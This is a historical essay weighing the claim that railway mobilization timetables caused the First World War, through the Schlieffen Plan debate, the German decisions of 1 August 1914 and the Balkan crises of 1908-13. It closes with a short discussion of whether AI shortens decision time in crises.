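Moltke's exercises seem to fit this pattern. In 1906 the French side attacked in Lorraine with fourteen corps. The German commander in the exercise sent his right wing through Belgium, but Moltke would have preferred to counterattack through Metz. In 1908 the French attacked on both sides of Metz, and four German armies turned south to meet them. Zuber concludes that the staff was preparing to beat a French offensive first and invade France later, if at all.

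If Zuber is right, the timetable thesis loses an essential premise, because an army that intends to wait for an attack can mobilize without starting a war.

### What the critics found

In a 2001 reply to Zuber, Terence Holmes argued from a close reading of the memorandum that Schlieffen aimed to get round the French army wherever it was, and that the march past Paris was a reluctant last resort. He also thought Germany could have formed many of the missing units after war broke out, since it had sent barely trained replacement troops into the field in 1866 and 1870. In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, Zuber replies that Schlieffen twice warned in the memorandum that an attack east of Paris would stall on the Aisne, the Marne or the Seine, so the Germans would have had to go west of the city and would have needed the missing divisions to do it.

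Gerhard Gross, a German military historian, found that Schlieffen often planned with troops he did not have. In a 1904 exercise he used 36 reserve divisions, although that year's deployment plan had only 20. When his officers objected, he reduced the number to 23 for the next exercise. Gross also asks why Schlieffen would have sent a plea for more troops only to Moltke, who did not show it even to the war minister. This is a serious problem for Zuber's explanation of the memorandum's purpose. But Zuber is right that the army could not have carried it out as written in 1906, because planners can only schedule trains for divisions that exist.

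Robert Foley, another historian, explains why Schlieffen might have left Russia out. In June 1905, with Russia losing its war against Japan, Schlieffen wrote to the chancellor that the Russian army would probably get worse. A German officer who had accompanied the Russians in the field sent an equally damning report that December. Zuber points to a German intelligence estimate of 1906 that Russia could still send about 25 divisions against Germany. Schlieffen may have known this and expected those divisions to fight badly. By 1914 Russia had recovered, and Moltke kept an army in the east.

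The critics also doubt that the exercises, which the General Staff called staff rides, reveal the war plan. Foley notes that it marked the reports on them only "secret" and sent copies to all 25 army corps, which would have been careless if the reports contained the real plan. Schlieffen also changed the course of an exercise when he wanted to teach something, so a war game in which Germany defended itself could have been just a lesson in defence.

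Gross has evidence about the 1905 staff ride that Zuber did not use. Zuber relied on a 1938 article that describes German troops fighting only in Belgium and Lorraine. Gross found notes on the same exercise among the papers of General Friedrich von Boetticher, who had studied the records before they burned. According to these notes, Schlieffen replayed the scenarios after winning the first round. In one replay his troops crossed the Seine near Rouen, west of Paris, on the 34th day. In another they passed east of Paris and pushed the French towards Switzerland by the 56th day. The article may therefore describe only the first round. Boetticher admired Schlieffen and had help from Schlieffen's son-in-law, so his notes are not neutral, but they contradict Zuber's claim that Schlieffen never practised an invasion of France.

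The deployment plans are better evidence than the exercises because they set out where real troops were to go. The table gives Zuber's figures from Dieckmann for 1899 and 1900, followed by plans that the critics quote from the official summaries. Each planning year ran from April to March. The totals for 1905-06 count each corps as two divisions.

| Year | Plan | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1899-1900, from October | I | 58 divisions in the west, 10 in the east |
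| 1899-1900, from October | II | 45 in the west, 23 in the east |
| 1900-01 | II | 24 in the west, 44 in the east |
| 1905-06 | I | 72 in the west, to advance through Belgium and the Netherlands |
| 1905-06 | II | 62 in the west, to advance by the same route |
| 1906-07 | I | All armies but one to turn left through Belgium |
| 1913-14 | Only plan | Main force in the west, one army in the east |

The early rows support Zuber's claim that Schlieffen was flexible, since for a time one of his plans sent most of the army against Russia. The later rows count heavily against the claim that he meant to stay on the defensive. The plan for 1905-06 used only the 72 divisions that existed and still sent them through the Low Countries. Foley places all eight armies north of Metz. Gross counts five of them, with about 39 divisions, between Thionville and the Dutch border, up from about 22 divisions the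 year before. Under the first plan for 1906-07, the Second Army was to advance towards Brussels, which would be an odd direction if it was waiting for a French attack in Lorraine.

Mombauer relies mainly on what Moltke and his colleagues wrote before and during the war. In 1909 Moltke told Conrad, his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, that he would send most of the army against France first. In 1911 he explained that France could be beaten quickly, while Russia could retreat into its vast territory and prolong the war. On 5 August 1914 he said that attacking France from German soil alone would have lost Germany three months. These statements are hard to reconcile with a defensive plan, and German troops entered Belgium before France had attacked.

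Her wartime sources show officers already arguing about Schlieffen's plan during the campaign, which also undermines Zuber's suggestion that officers invented the plan after the war to excuse their defeat. In September 1914 a Bavarian general at headquarters complained in his diary that Moltke's staff could only "run Schlieffen's film" and were helpless when the roll got stuck.

### Where the dispute stands

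Zuber's own list of contributions to the debate runs to 2014, when Holmes published another article and William O'Neil published a book on the plan. Ehlert and colleagues think that calling the plan a myth "falls short of historical reality", but they credit Zuber with provoking useful research. Zuber did not allow his chapter from the German edition of their book to appear in the English one. His critics are not united either. According to *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*, an online survey of the literature, Holmes did not find the work of Gross, Foley or Mombauer helpful in his dispute with Zuber.

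The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Gross accepts that the memorandum was not a detailed operational plan and describes it as guidance for Schlieffen's successor. Mombauer agrees that Germany went to war in 1914 with Moltke's plan, not Schlieffen's. They still disagree with Zuber about whether Germany meant to attack France or wait for a French attack. The deployment orders and Moltke's statements support Zuber's critics on this point. Mombauer thinks the debate is of "very little consequence" for what historians know about the war's origins.

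### A document, an intention and a deployment

The label "Schlieffen Plan" tends to combine three separate facts: Schlieffen wrote a document, the generals intended to attack France first, and they had no other deployment ready in July 1914. These facts matter more to the timetable thesis than the label does.

The document existed. Zuber says Schlieffen's daughters owned the original in 1914 and kept it with the family photographs, but Gross traces it to the General Staff and then to the iron cabinet of the official archive's president. Either way, it had little direct effect in 1914. Four of Moltke's senior officers said they had never seen it while serving on the staff, and the staff drew up new railway schedules every year. The document's existence therefore gives almost no support to the timetable thesis, and Zuber would not refute the thesis by proving that the document was only a plea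 for more troops.

Germany's intention to attack France first is also well established, and it supports Taylor's claim that German mobilization led directly to an invasion. But the intention came from a judgement about which enemy Germany could beat quickly, and in 1900 Schlieffen had been willing to prepare to attack Russia first. Bethmann had read about the intention in 1912, so the politicians did not discover it too late.

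The best support for the strong form of the thesis is that Germany had no other deployment plan. After the General Staff stopped updating its eastern plan in April 1913, mobilizing the German army meant preparing to attack France, and the plan for Liège meant invading Belgium within days. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase "all-or-nothing" describes this position better than it describes Russia's. Zuber found flexibility in Moltke's exercises, but it concerned where to fight the French, so it would not have helped a government that wanted to avoid war with France. But by July 1914 Germany had been without a second plan for only fifteen months, and its own staff officers had chosen to give it up.

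## Could the German army have been sent only against Russia on 1 August?

On 1 August 1914, within minutes of ordering mobilization, the Kaiser asked to send the army only against Russia, a campaign his General Staff had stopped preparing. Moltke replied that this was impossible, an answer Tuchman heavily emphasized. If Moltke was right, Germany could not have fought Russia without also deploying against France.

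### From five o'clock to eleven

Most retellings follow Moltke's account in *Erinnerungen* (1922), which his widow published after his death. Officers spent much of Saturday, 1 August, waiting for a decision. Major von Nida, who was bound for Liège, recalled waiting for hours at the General Staff and going home without the mobilization order (quoted by Mombauer). The Kaiser signed it at about five that afternoon. The order, as German History in Documents and Images prints it, names no enemy, but the army had only one plan for its main forces.

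Moltke was on his way back to the General Staff when he received an order to return to the palace. He found the Kaiser, Bethmann Hollweg, the war minister and several others delighted by a telegram from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky reported that Grey was offering to keep France out of the war if Germany took no hostile action against it.

The Kaiser concluded that the whole army could simply deploy in the east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. He said that planning the existing deployment had taken a year of hard work, and that troops sent east without preparation would be a disorderly crowd of armed men with no food. The Kaiser said, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer", which hurt Moltke badly.

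Apart from the timetables, Moltke objected that if the German army marched into Russia, it would have a mobilized French army behind it. France had ordered its mobilization that afternoon, and he did not believe that Britain could hold the French back. As a guarantee, he wanted France to hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul temporarily. The others rejected this because it would show distrust of Britain.

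Eventually they compromised. The army would complete its planned deployment, and Moltke could then move as much of it east as the Kaiser liked. The Germans replied to London on these terms, and the Kaiser also telegraphed King George V. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he told the King that for "technical reasons" he could no longer cancel the mobilization, but that he would not attack France if the British fleet and army guaranteed French neutrality.

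The next dispute was over Luxembourg. The 16th Division, at Trier, was due to enter the country on the first day of mobilization to protect railways that the German deployment needed. Bethmann said this would threaten France and make the British guarantee worthless. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told an aide to halt the division. When Moltke protested, he was told to use other railways. He went home, wept, and refused to sign the telegram confirming the halt order, which had already gone out by telephone.

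At about eleven that night the Kaiser sent for Moltke again and showed him a telegram from King George, who knew nothing of any British guarantee and thought there must have been a misunderstanding. "Now you can do what you like", the Kaiser said, and Moltke ordered the 16th Division into Luxembourg.

### Moltke as a witness

Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, ill and without notes, soon after losing his post. He meant it only for his wife and warned that some dates might be wrong. He dates the news of Russia's general mobilization to 28 or 29 July. His widow's footnote corrects this to 30 July, but Berlin heard on the 31st. She wanted to publish the account to defend her husband against those who blamed him for the defeat on the Marne, and in 1919 she had also hoped it would help Germany at Versailles by proving that its government had not wanted the war.

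The Kaiser's telegram also cites technical reasons, which supports the outline of Moltke's story. But it conflicts with Moltke's claim that nobody else seemed to consider the danger of a French attack from behind. The Kaiser made a British guarantee his condition, so he had evidently considered the danger, though he trusted the British more than Moltke did.

Moltke also gave a misleading reason that night for the new order to the 16th Division. He wrote that France's mobilization had just become known, although he had used it as an argument in the palace hours earlier.

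Later writers have exaggerated the part the railways played in this scene. A passage by Tuchman, reprinted on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), has Moltke envisioning 11,000 trains tangled in "a grotesque ruin". Moltke's own account contains no such vision. He did remark that any change must do terrible harm when every train is timed to the minute, but he was talking about halting one division, not about sending the whole army east. HistoryNet writes that Moltke saw only chaos in the Kaiser's proposal, but he was also worried about the French army.

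### The plan that Moltke had given up

The Kaiser's remark about the elder Moltke was partly fair. *The Marne, 1914*, in the passage reposted by *El labrador y la serpiente*, describes how the prospect of a two-front war led the elder Moltke to doubt that Germany could quickly defeat France and then turn east. But he doubted quick victories in general, and in his last speech to parliament, in May 1890, he warned of wars that might last seven or even thirty years.

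Two years earlier, the younger Moltke could have given a different answer himself. The mobilization schedule for 1911-12, which Ehlert and colleagues print in summary, includes a Great Eastern Deployment for a war in which France stayed neutral. Four armies were to assemble between Thorn and Tilsit, along the border with Russian Poland and Lithuania, while three watched France. The table omits one reserve corps that guarded the northern coast under both plans.

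| Front | Great Eastern Deployment, 1911-12 | Only deployment, 1913-14 |
|---|---|---|
| East | 14 active and 7 reserve corps | 3 active and 1 reserve corps |
| West | 12 active and 5 reserve corps | 23 active and 11 reserve corps |

The planners had also prepared for the danger that Moltke raised on 1 August, a French attack after the trains had started east. Under the orders of 1912, most of the western troops would wait in their garrisons, with trains ready, until the direction of the French advance was clear. Their commanders were to avoid anything that France could regard as a threat. An Italian army of five corps was to help hold Alsace.

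This deployment would have been slow. The eastern railways were so overloaded that the planners expected to move many units again after they left their trains. In the 1911-12 version, the active corps of one army would be ready to march on the sixteenth day, but another army would not be ready until the twenty-third.

The German General Staff stopped preparing a plan for deployment against Russia alone in April 1913. Annika Mombauer, in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, traces the decision to Moltke's belief that France and Russia would both mobilize at once, no matter which of them the dispute began with. The planners wrote in the 1913-14 schedule that they did not expect a war against Russia alone, given the popular mood in France. If Russia alone declared war, German diplomats would have to make France state its position. Germany's ultimatum to France on 31 July followed this approach.

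The forecast was reasonable, and France did mobilize on 1 August. But a second plan is most useful when the forecast behind the first is wrong. The 1913-14 schedule still allowed for Russia staying neutral, in which case the army in East Prussia could go west, but it did not allow for France staying neutral. The staff kept an eastern deployment map as a "study", but it showed only where the armies should stand, without a timetable for getting them there.

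### Staabs and his four armies

The main challenge to Moltke's answer came from Staabs, a retired general who had headed the General Staff's railway section. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts", 1925), he argued that four of the seven armies could have been in the east by 15 August, which is the schedule Tuchman reports.

Staabs had an interest in saying so. Moltke's account, published three years earlier, had made the railway timetable look like the reason Germany could not confine itself to an eastern war. Staabs could defend his old section's reputation by showing that its officers could have done what Moltke had called impossible. Moltke was dead and could not reply. Staabs also had years to work on the problem, which in 1914 would have fallen to Wilhelm Groener, who was then in charge of the railways.

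Staabs divided the army as the abandoned plan did, with four armies in the east and three in the west, so his date of 15 August, the fourteenth day of mobilization, can be checked against that plan. Counting from the same first day of mobilization, planners with months to prepare had expected one eastern army's active corps to be ready on 17 August and another army on 24 August. Staabs was therefore claiming that the railwaymen could have improvised a faster deployment than the one they had once planned. He may have counted troops as deployed when they left their trains, and the lines may have improved since 1911, but these explanations would have to account for a difference of up to nine days.

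The army would also have had to send 11 active corps and 6 reserve corps east instead of west, as the plan in force required. At 140 trains for an active corps and 85 for a reserve corps, that is about 2,050 trains, not counting cavalry or extra supplies. Each train would have needed a new route, and the troops would have needed new stopping places, unloading points and billets.

The strongest point in Staabs's favour is the time available. Reservists had to reach their depots whichever enemy the army fought, so the railway section would have had about five days, until the main body left on 6 August, to draw up a new timetable while also running the mobilization. Conrad's railway office asked for one day to work out a smaller change and then advised against most of it. With five days, the Germans could probably have started a rough, slow movement to the east, but it is much harder to believe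 that they could have had four armies in place by 15 August.

Staabs's scheme also depended on what France did. The old plan left 17 corps in the west, compared with the 34 that went there in 1914. By the spring of 1914 the Italians were promising three corps instead of five, and they sent none. The planners of 1912 had expected France to attack if most of the German army went east. Years before the war, Moltke had told the Foreign Office that he did not believe in French neutrality, and that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt, Germany must declare war on France at once. So even if Staabs was right about the railways, Moltke would still have had a serious reason to refuse.

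### Why a pause was easier

The staff needed a new timetable to redirect the army, but could pause it simply by keeping troops from leaving. The Kaiser showed that this was possible when he halted the 16th Division, and the army obeyed him against the wishes of Moltke, its chief of staff. The division occupied Luxembourg the next day, on the date in the plan. Moltke had feared that the halt would throw the deployment into confusion, but the western armies still assembled on schedule. This was an easy test, because the halt involved only one division for a few hours, before any of the main body had left for the frontier.

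The compromise sent to London implied a much longer pause. The army was to deploy in the west but not attack France. To keep this promise, the Germans would have had to stay out of Luxembourg and Belgium, and so give up the surprise attack on Liège planned for the night of 5 August. They would still have had some chance of taking the fortress later, since the 1913-14 schedule already provided for a second attack by three divisions on about the tenth day if the first failed.

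A delay would still have hurt Germany militarily. Moltke ordered the early attack mainly because he hoped to capture the railway from Aachen to Liège intact, and the Belgians would have had more time to wreck it. The French and Russians would also have kept mobilizing. Germany could therefore have paused for several days, but at increasing risk, and it had little reason to accept that risk without a diplomatic offer. The offer that had prompted the halt was a misunderstanding. Even if Grey had meant it, France had promised to support Russia, and there is no sign that France had agreed to stay neutral.

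An even simpler way to pause would have been not to sign the mobilization order. Moltke was convinced that the Kaiser would not have signed it if Lichnowsky's telegram had come half an hour earlier.

The episode therefore gives only limited support to the strong form of the timetable thesis. Moltke was probably right that he could not send a battle-ready army east at short notice, but largely because his staff had stopped preparing to do so. The railways had been slow and overcrowded in the eastern plan too, yet planners had found a way to use them. The deployment also recovered quickly from the Luxembourg halt, which suggests that the German end of the system was less tightly coupled than Moltke believed.

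The episode better supports Trachtenberg's claim that civilians kept control. Bethmann and the Kaiser stopped an operation that Moltke considered essential, and Moltke could only refuse to sign the telegram. Their delight at the news from London fits poorly with Copeland's view that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one or a settlement. But neither proposed calling off the war against Russia, which Germany declared that evening. They may have hoped to fight Russia while it was still relatively weak, without also having to fight France.

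The view that railways changed incentives explains Moltke's behaviour best. He wanted to seize the Luxembourg lines before the French could, and he would not send the army east while France was already mobilizing. For both reasons, he would have feared the consequences of waiting or turning east even if a second timetable had been ready.

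## Did mobilization lead to war in the crises of 1908 to 1913?

The strong form of the timetable thesis depends on the claim that nobody could stop a mobilization, and the crises between 1908 and 1913 test that claim. In the winter of 1912-13, the Russian and Austro-Hungarian armies stood ready for months without fighting, and then their governments sent the extra men home. If military measures lead to war by themselves, that winter should have ended in war. A pause on 1 August 1914 would have required several armies to stand ready in the same way for days.

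### Bosnia, October 1908 to March 1909

Austria-Hungary had occupied the Ottoman provinces of Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, and on 6 October 1908 it announced that it was annexing them. Serbia, which had hoped to gain the provinces, called up reservists and demanded compensation. Over the winter Austria-Hungary reinforced its garrisons in Bosnia, and by March 1909 it was preparing to mobilize against Serbia.

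Russia supported Serbia's demands but was in no condition to fight. On 22 March Germany asked the Russian government for a plain answer on whether it would recognize the annexation, and threatened to let Austria-Hungary do as it liked unless Russia agreed. Russia accepted the next day. Serbia gave way on 31 March and promised to reduce its army to the strength of the previous spring. Austria-Hungary had already agreed to pay the Ottoman government 2.5 million Turkish pounds.

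The Bosnian crisis lasted almost six months, compared with twelve days between the ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war in 1914. It is weak evidence on whether mobilization leads to war, because Russia never mobilized. In January 1909 Moltke had written to Conrad that Germany would mobilize its whole army as soon as Russia mobilized. Russia's weakness kept it from mobilizing, so nobody learned whether the Kaiser would have let Moltke do this.

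Russians remembered the outcome as a disgrace. Roads to the Great War (2025), a history blog, reports that the Russian press called it a "diplomatic Tsushima", after the 1905 battle in which Japan destroyed a Russian fleet. Count Thurn, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, warned repeatedly in 1912 and 1913 that Russia's leaders badly needed peace but would accept an almost hopeless war rather than another humiliation.

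### The winter of 1912-13

In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire and quickly took most of its European territory. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, where Serbia wanted a port. Austria-Hungary was determined to keep Serbia away from the sea and wanted an independent Albania on that coast.

Russia held a trial mobilization that autumn. It then kept its oldest class of conscripts in service past their discharge date, which, according to Stevenson, added 350,000 men to the standing army. Austria-Hungary strengthened its corps in Galicia, opposite Russia, and later those in Bosnia and Dalmatia, opposite Serbia and Montenegro. By early 1913 the armies of Europe had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than in a normal year, and the retained Russians made up almost half of the increase.

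Keeping conscripts in service longer was much less disruptive than mobilizing. The men were already trained and in their barracks, so the army did not need to clear the railways. It could release them at any time without spoiling the schedules for a general mobilization, and in the meantime its units would need fewer reservists to reach war strength. A government could therefore take an easily reversible step that reduced what it would lose by waiting to mobilize.

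Each side's measures still alarmed the other. Each government could point to the other's extra troops as a reason to keep its own, and neither wanted to reduce first, so they reduced together. In February 1913 the Austro-Hungarian Emperor sent Prince Gottfried Hohenlohe, a former military attaché whom the Tsar liked, to St Petersburg with a personal letter. In March the two governments announced that Russia would release the retained conscripts and Austria-Hungary would reduce its forces in Galicia. Austria-Hungary kept its reinforcements in Bosnia because its quarrel with Serbia and Montenegro continued.

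Diplomats had made the stand-down easier by settling part of the original dispute. From December 1912 the ambassadors of the great powers met in London under Sir Edward Grey. They agreed to create an Albanian state, and Serbia gave up its claim to a port. The stand-down might not have happened without a political bargain.

The winter's measures also cost Austria-Hungary several hundred million crowns and kept thousands of reservists away from their work and families for months. After paying so much for a partial success, the government had good reason not to mobilize and stand down again. Even a smooth stand-down can therefore make the next one less likely.

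### The partial mobilization that Kokovtsov stopped

Russia came closest to mobilizing in November 1912. Most of what historians know about this comes from the memoirs of Kokovtsov, then prime minister. On 23 November the Tsar called him to a meeting with war minister Sukhomlinov, foreign minister Sazonov and a few others. The Tsar told them that he and his generals had decided the day before to mobilize the whole Kiev military district and part of the Warsaw district, and to prepare to mobilize Odessa. Sukhomlinov had the telegrams ready to send. The Tsar stressed that he intended to act only against Austria-Hungary, not Germany.

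Kokovtsov replied that the measure was a mobilization, whatever the Tsar chose to call it. He argued that Austria-Hungary would respond and Germany would have to support its ally, so Russia would face both in a war for which it was not ready. He also objected that Russia had not consulted France, which would be drawn into such a war. He suggested instead keeping the oldest conscripts for up to six more months, which the Tsar could order on his own authority. Sazonov agreed with him, and the Tsar dropped the mobilization.

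Kokovtsov was right to worry about Germany. On 22 November the Kaiser had promised Austria-Hungary his support in all circumstances, and on 2 December Bethmann Hollweg publicly confirmed the alliance in parliament. But German policy was less united than this suggests. Bethmann's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, had just published a newspaper article advising Austria-Hungary against military action, which annoyed officials in Vienna.

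Kokovtsov wrote that Sukhomlinov gave way without much argument and had been planning to leave for a holiday abroad. If this is true, the war minister had no idea how serious his proposal was, which supports Taylor's claim that leaders misunderstood mobilization. The detail needs some caution because Kokovtsov disliked Sukhomlinov and wrote in exile after the war, when the story made him look wise. It is more certain that Russia kept the conscripts and did not mobilize the districts.

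The episode also counts against the idea that ignorance explains July 1914. In 1912 the Tsar and Sazonov had both heard a clear warning that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary could bring in Germany. Twenty months later they approved a similar scheme in principle, with the Warsaw district left out. By then Russia was stronger, and Kokovtsov, whom the Tsar had dismissed early in 1914, was no longer there to object.

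### Scutari and the October ultimatum

The next crisis concerned Scutari, a town in northern Albania that Montenegro was besieging with Serbian help. The great powers had assigned it to Albania. In April 1913 ships from five of them blockaded the Montenegrin coast, but the Montenegrins took the town anyway on 23 April. Austria-Hungary threatened to expel them by force and prepared to mobilize its troops in Bosnia. On 4 May King Nicholas of Montenegro gave up the town, and an international force occupied it. Russia had sent no ships, but it had accepted the blockade and did not want to fight for Scutari.

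In the autumn of 1913 Serbian troops were on Albanian territory again, after border fighting with Albanians. On 18 October Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw them. Russia advised Serbia to comply, and Serbia withdrew in time. Austria-Hungary had succeeded without repeating the previous winter's costly reinforcements, which probably made a short ultimatum look cheap and effective. Its government used one again in July 1914.

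### How far each crisis went

The table compares the main measures of Austria-Hungary and Russia. July 1914 is included for comparison.

| Crisis | State | Reinforcement | Partial mobilization | General mobilization | Was Germany a target? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1908-09 | Austria-Hungary | Yes, in Bosnia | Prepared against Serbia | No | No | Serbia gave way |
| Bosnia, 1908-09 | Russia | No major measures | No | No | No | Russia accepted the annexation |
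| Winter of 1912-13 | Austria-Hungary | Yes, in Galicia, Bosnia and Dalmatia | Close to it in Bosnia | No | No | Reduced in Galicia, March 1913 |
| Winter of 1912-13 | Russia | Yes, 350,000 conscripts kept | Proposed and dropped | No | Not intentionally | Released conscripts, March 1913 |
| Scutari, April-May 1913 | Austria-Hungary | Yes, in Bosnia | Prepared | No | No | Montenegro gave up the town |
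| Albania, October 1913 | Austria-Hungary | No major measures | No | No | No | Serbia withdrew |
| July 1914 | Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | War |

Some historians call the Austro-Hungarian measures of 1912-13 a partial mobilization. The label is reasonable for Bosnia, where the army called up reservists and brought units close to war strength. If those measures count, they are one example of a partial mobilization by a great power that ended without a general war.

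### What the stand-downs prove

The simplest reading is that armies could prepare for war, wait and go home, so the preparations of 1914 cannot explain the war without some further cause. There are several candidates. Stevenson thinks Germany and Austria-Hungary challenged their rivals more radically in July 1914, over differences that were harder to settle by compromise. Copeland puts more weight on Germany, which had restrained Austria-Hungary in the earlier crises. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's murder also removed an influential opponent of war as well as providing a reason for it, since he had opposed war with Serbia in 1913 while Conrad urged it.

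A defender of the timetable thesis can answer that these crises did not test it. No great power ordered general mobilization between 1908 and 1913, and none mobilized against Germany. The thesis depends on what followed the Russian and German general mobilizations of 1914, and the earlier stand-downs do not show that the powers could have reversed those.

Early Franco-Russian plans also give some support to the view that general mobilization was far more dangerous than keeping extra conscripts through the winter. Luntinen describes talks in 1891 at which the two general staffs agreed to start any war against the Triple Alliance on the first day of mobilization. Obruchev, the Russian chief of staff, planned to send cavalry over the frontier to disrupt the enemy's mobilization. By 1914, however, the French government was keeping its troops back from the border.

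The two readings address different claims. The stand-downs refute the broad claim that military measures by themselves lead governments into war, since two rival powers reinforced against each other for months and then stopped. They do not test the narrower claim about general mobilization. The November meeting is more useful for that claim than the troop numbers, because Kokovtsov argued against mobilizing on the grounds that it would bring in Germany, and his colleagues chose a safer measure. This fits both Trachtenberg's view of what leaders knew and the weak form of the timetable thesis.

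### How each crisis changed the next

Both readings treat the crises as separate trials of the same system, but Stevenson (1997) argued in *Militarization and diplomacy in Europe before 1914* that each crisis raised military readiness and left relations between the powers more dangerous than before. In a passage reprinted as *The Cumulative Breakdown of Peace by 1914* (2020), he writes that no single confrontation could have had the effect of a whole series, each coming sooner after the last and more acute.

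Part of this effect came through army laws. The Balkan victories of 1912 strengthened Serbia, which frightened Austria-Hungary and ended Hungarian resistance to a larger army. They also encouraged Germany to pass its army law of 1913. The French and Russian expansions followed, though Russia's was less directly connected with the Balkans. The second Moroccan crisis of 1911, a colonial dispute in which France and Germany came close to war, had already led Germany to shift spending from battleships to the army. Some Germans concluded from that crisis that the navy was a poor means of pressure and a stronger army might work better.

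The crises also led to new procedures. Stevenson connects Russia's Period Preparatory to War with the way successive alerts had accustomed leaders to thinking about war. Russia issued the regulation for these measures in March 1913, the same month it agreed to release the retained conscripts, so it was preparing to get ready faster in the next crisis even as it stood down from this one.

Governments drew conflicting lessons from the crises. Russia's leaders had learned from Bosnia not to show weakness again, an attitude that Stevenson compares to the "Munich complex" of the Western powers after 1938. Austria-Hungary had learned in October 1913 that Serbia would obey a short ultimatum and that Russia would advise it to. Grey had learned that a conference could settle a Balkan quarrel, and on 26 July 1914 he proposed another one, which Germany rejected. Each lesson fairly summarized a past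 event, but Austria-Hungary could not repeat its success if Russia was determined not to show weakness.

Stevenson's argument weakens the first reading without refuting it. The crises did end peacefully in 1909 and 1913, but those endings helped make the next crisis harder to end. The argument also makes the timetable thesis a less complete explanation, because much of what changed between 1908 and 1914 lay outside the mobilization schedules. Popular nationalism is one example. The German Defence League, founded in 1912 to campaign for a bigger army, grew to 360,000 affiliated members.

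### Reasoning from a few cases

Even if the crises had been independent, four peaceful endings would be weak evidence about the risk of war. If each of the four crises in the table before July 1914 had carried a 20 per cent chance of a general war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would have been 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Europe could therefore have run a serious risk each time and still reached July 1914 at peace. If the risk rose with each crisis, as Stevenson's account implies, the early peaceful outcomes are even weaker evidence about the later risk.

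A harder problem is that governments choose when to mobilize, and they are most likely to order general mobilization when they already expect or want war. General mobilization would therefore often precede war even if it did nothing to cause it. The Balkan states, for example, mobilized at the start of October 1912 and were all at war within three weeks, but their intention to attack caused the mobilization, so the sequence is not evidence that mobilization causes war.

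The comparison is also difficult because historians have studied some crises more than others. In a debate published with colleagues, Jervis remarks that questions of guilt and responsibility carry most weight when events end badly for everyone. People have examined the telegrams of July 1914 for more than a century, while the mutual reduction of March 1913 has attracted far less interest. The comparison may therefore leave out near misses because few people have looked for them.

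A larger sample would help if the cases were similar enough. *Mobilization follies in international relations* (2019) examines 68 public mobilizations, along with six by Balkan states between 1878 and 1909. It studies weak states that mobilize in the hope that other powers will force a stronger opponent to make concessions, and why only some of them avoid war when this fails. Serbia's call-up in 1908 fits this description well, but Russia's position in July 1914 does not, because Russia was a great power.

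Two closer comparisons come from outside these years. Prussia mobilized against Austria in November 1850 and backed down within weeks. Czechoslovakia ordered general mobilization against Germany in September 1938, and a week later its allies made it surrender territory without a fight. Both cases show that a state can stand down after a general mobilization. But neither opponent believed, as the German General Staff did in 1914, that it had to defeat a second great power before the mobilizing army was ready.

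## Does AI shorten decision time and reward moving first?

In July 1914 governments had little time to negotiate, and several believed they would lose something by acting second. A technology can produce one of these conditions without the other. A warship's automatic gun must fire within seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the crew has almost no decision time, which is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is still useful. But the gun gives neither side a reason to attack first. The railways that Russia planned for 1917 gave Germany a possible reason to fight early, but Germany had years to decide.

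In nuclear strategy, short decision time and an advantage to moving first are linked. A government with safely hidden submarines can wait out a warning, and even a strike, because it can still retaliate afterward. If AI helped a rival find the submarines, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared, that government would have to decide whether to launch before the rival's missiles landed, even if they flew no faster than before, and the rival would gain more by striking first.

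### How many messages fit into a crisis

A rough measure of decision time is the number of messages governments can send and have answered before someone takes an irreversible step. It equals the time available divided by the time one exchange takes, rounded down. In this table, the two days between the Russian and German orders for general mobilization are historical, and the other figures are invented.

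| Situation | Time available | Time for one exchange | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow crisis | 72 hours | 12 hours | 6 |
| From Russia's order to Germany's, 1914 | about 48 hours | 12 hours | 4 |
| Fast crisis | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 |
| Fast crisis with quicker replies | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 |

Twelve hours is a cautious guess for 1914. On 1 August the Germans took about six hours to learn that Britain had not offered to keep France neutral. Clerks had to decode each message, and ministers had to meet and agree on a reply.

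AI could reduce the time available for a decision by speeding up weapons and targeting, and it could reduce the time each exchange between governments takes by speeding up translation and analysis. If both times halve, there is still time for the same number of exchanges. There is time for fewer if weapons speed up more than governments do, which seems likely as long as aides still have to find a president, explain the situation and get a decision.

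AI could also give earlier warning. If software detected an army's preparations a day sooner, two governments that needed twelve hours to exchange messages would have time for two more exchanges. But early signs are harder to interpret. On 27 July 1914, the German and French attachés in St Petersburg both mistook Russia's preparations for mobilization. A system that picks up fainter signs will raise more false alarms unless it is also better at telling the signs apart.

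### Military and nuclear decisions

Writers on military AI often compare a war that escalates faster than leaders can control to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs made the crash worse, and the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 per cent in five minutes, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. In an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre warned of a similar "flash war". Regulators limit such crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but Scharre points out that battlefields have none. A stock exchange can impose them because every trader has accepted its rules, but no one has that authority over rival states. A missile strike also cannot be undone, while share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

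The comparison with automated trading is weaker on who decides. Traders had handed the buying and selling over to their programs, but people still decide whether to go to war, even though many drones and other weapons already have fully automated modes for engaging targets, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes.

AI systems that only advise leaders could still hurry them into war. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a flash war in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange one morning in May 2024. Neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused the war. Because the story is fiction, it cannot show how likely such a war is.

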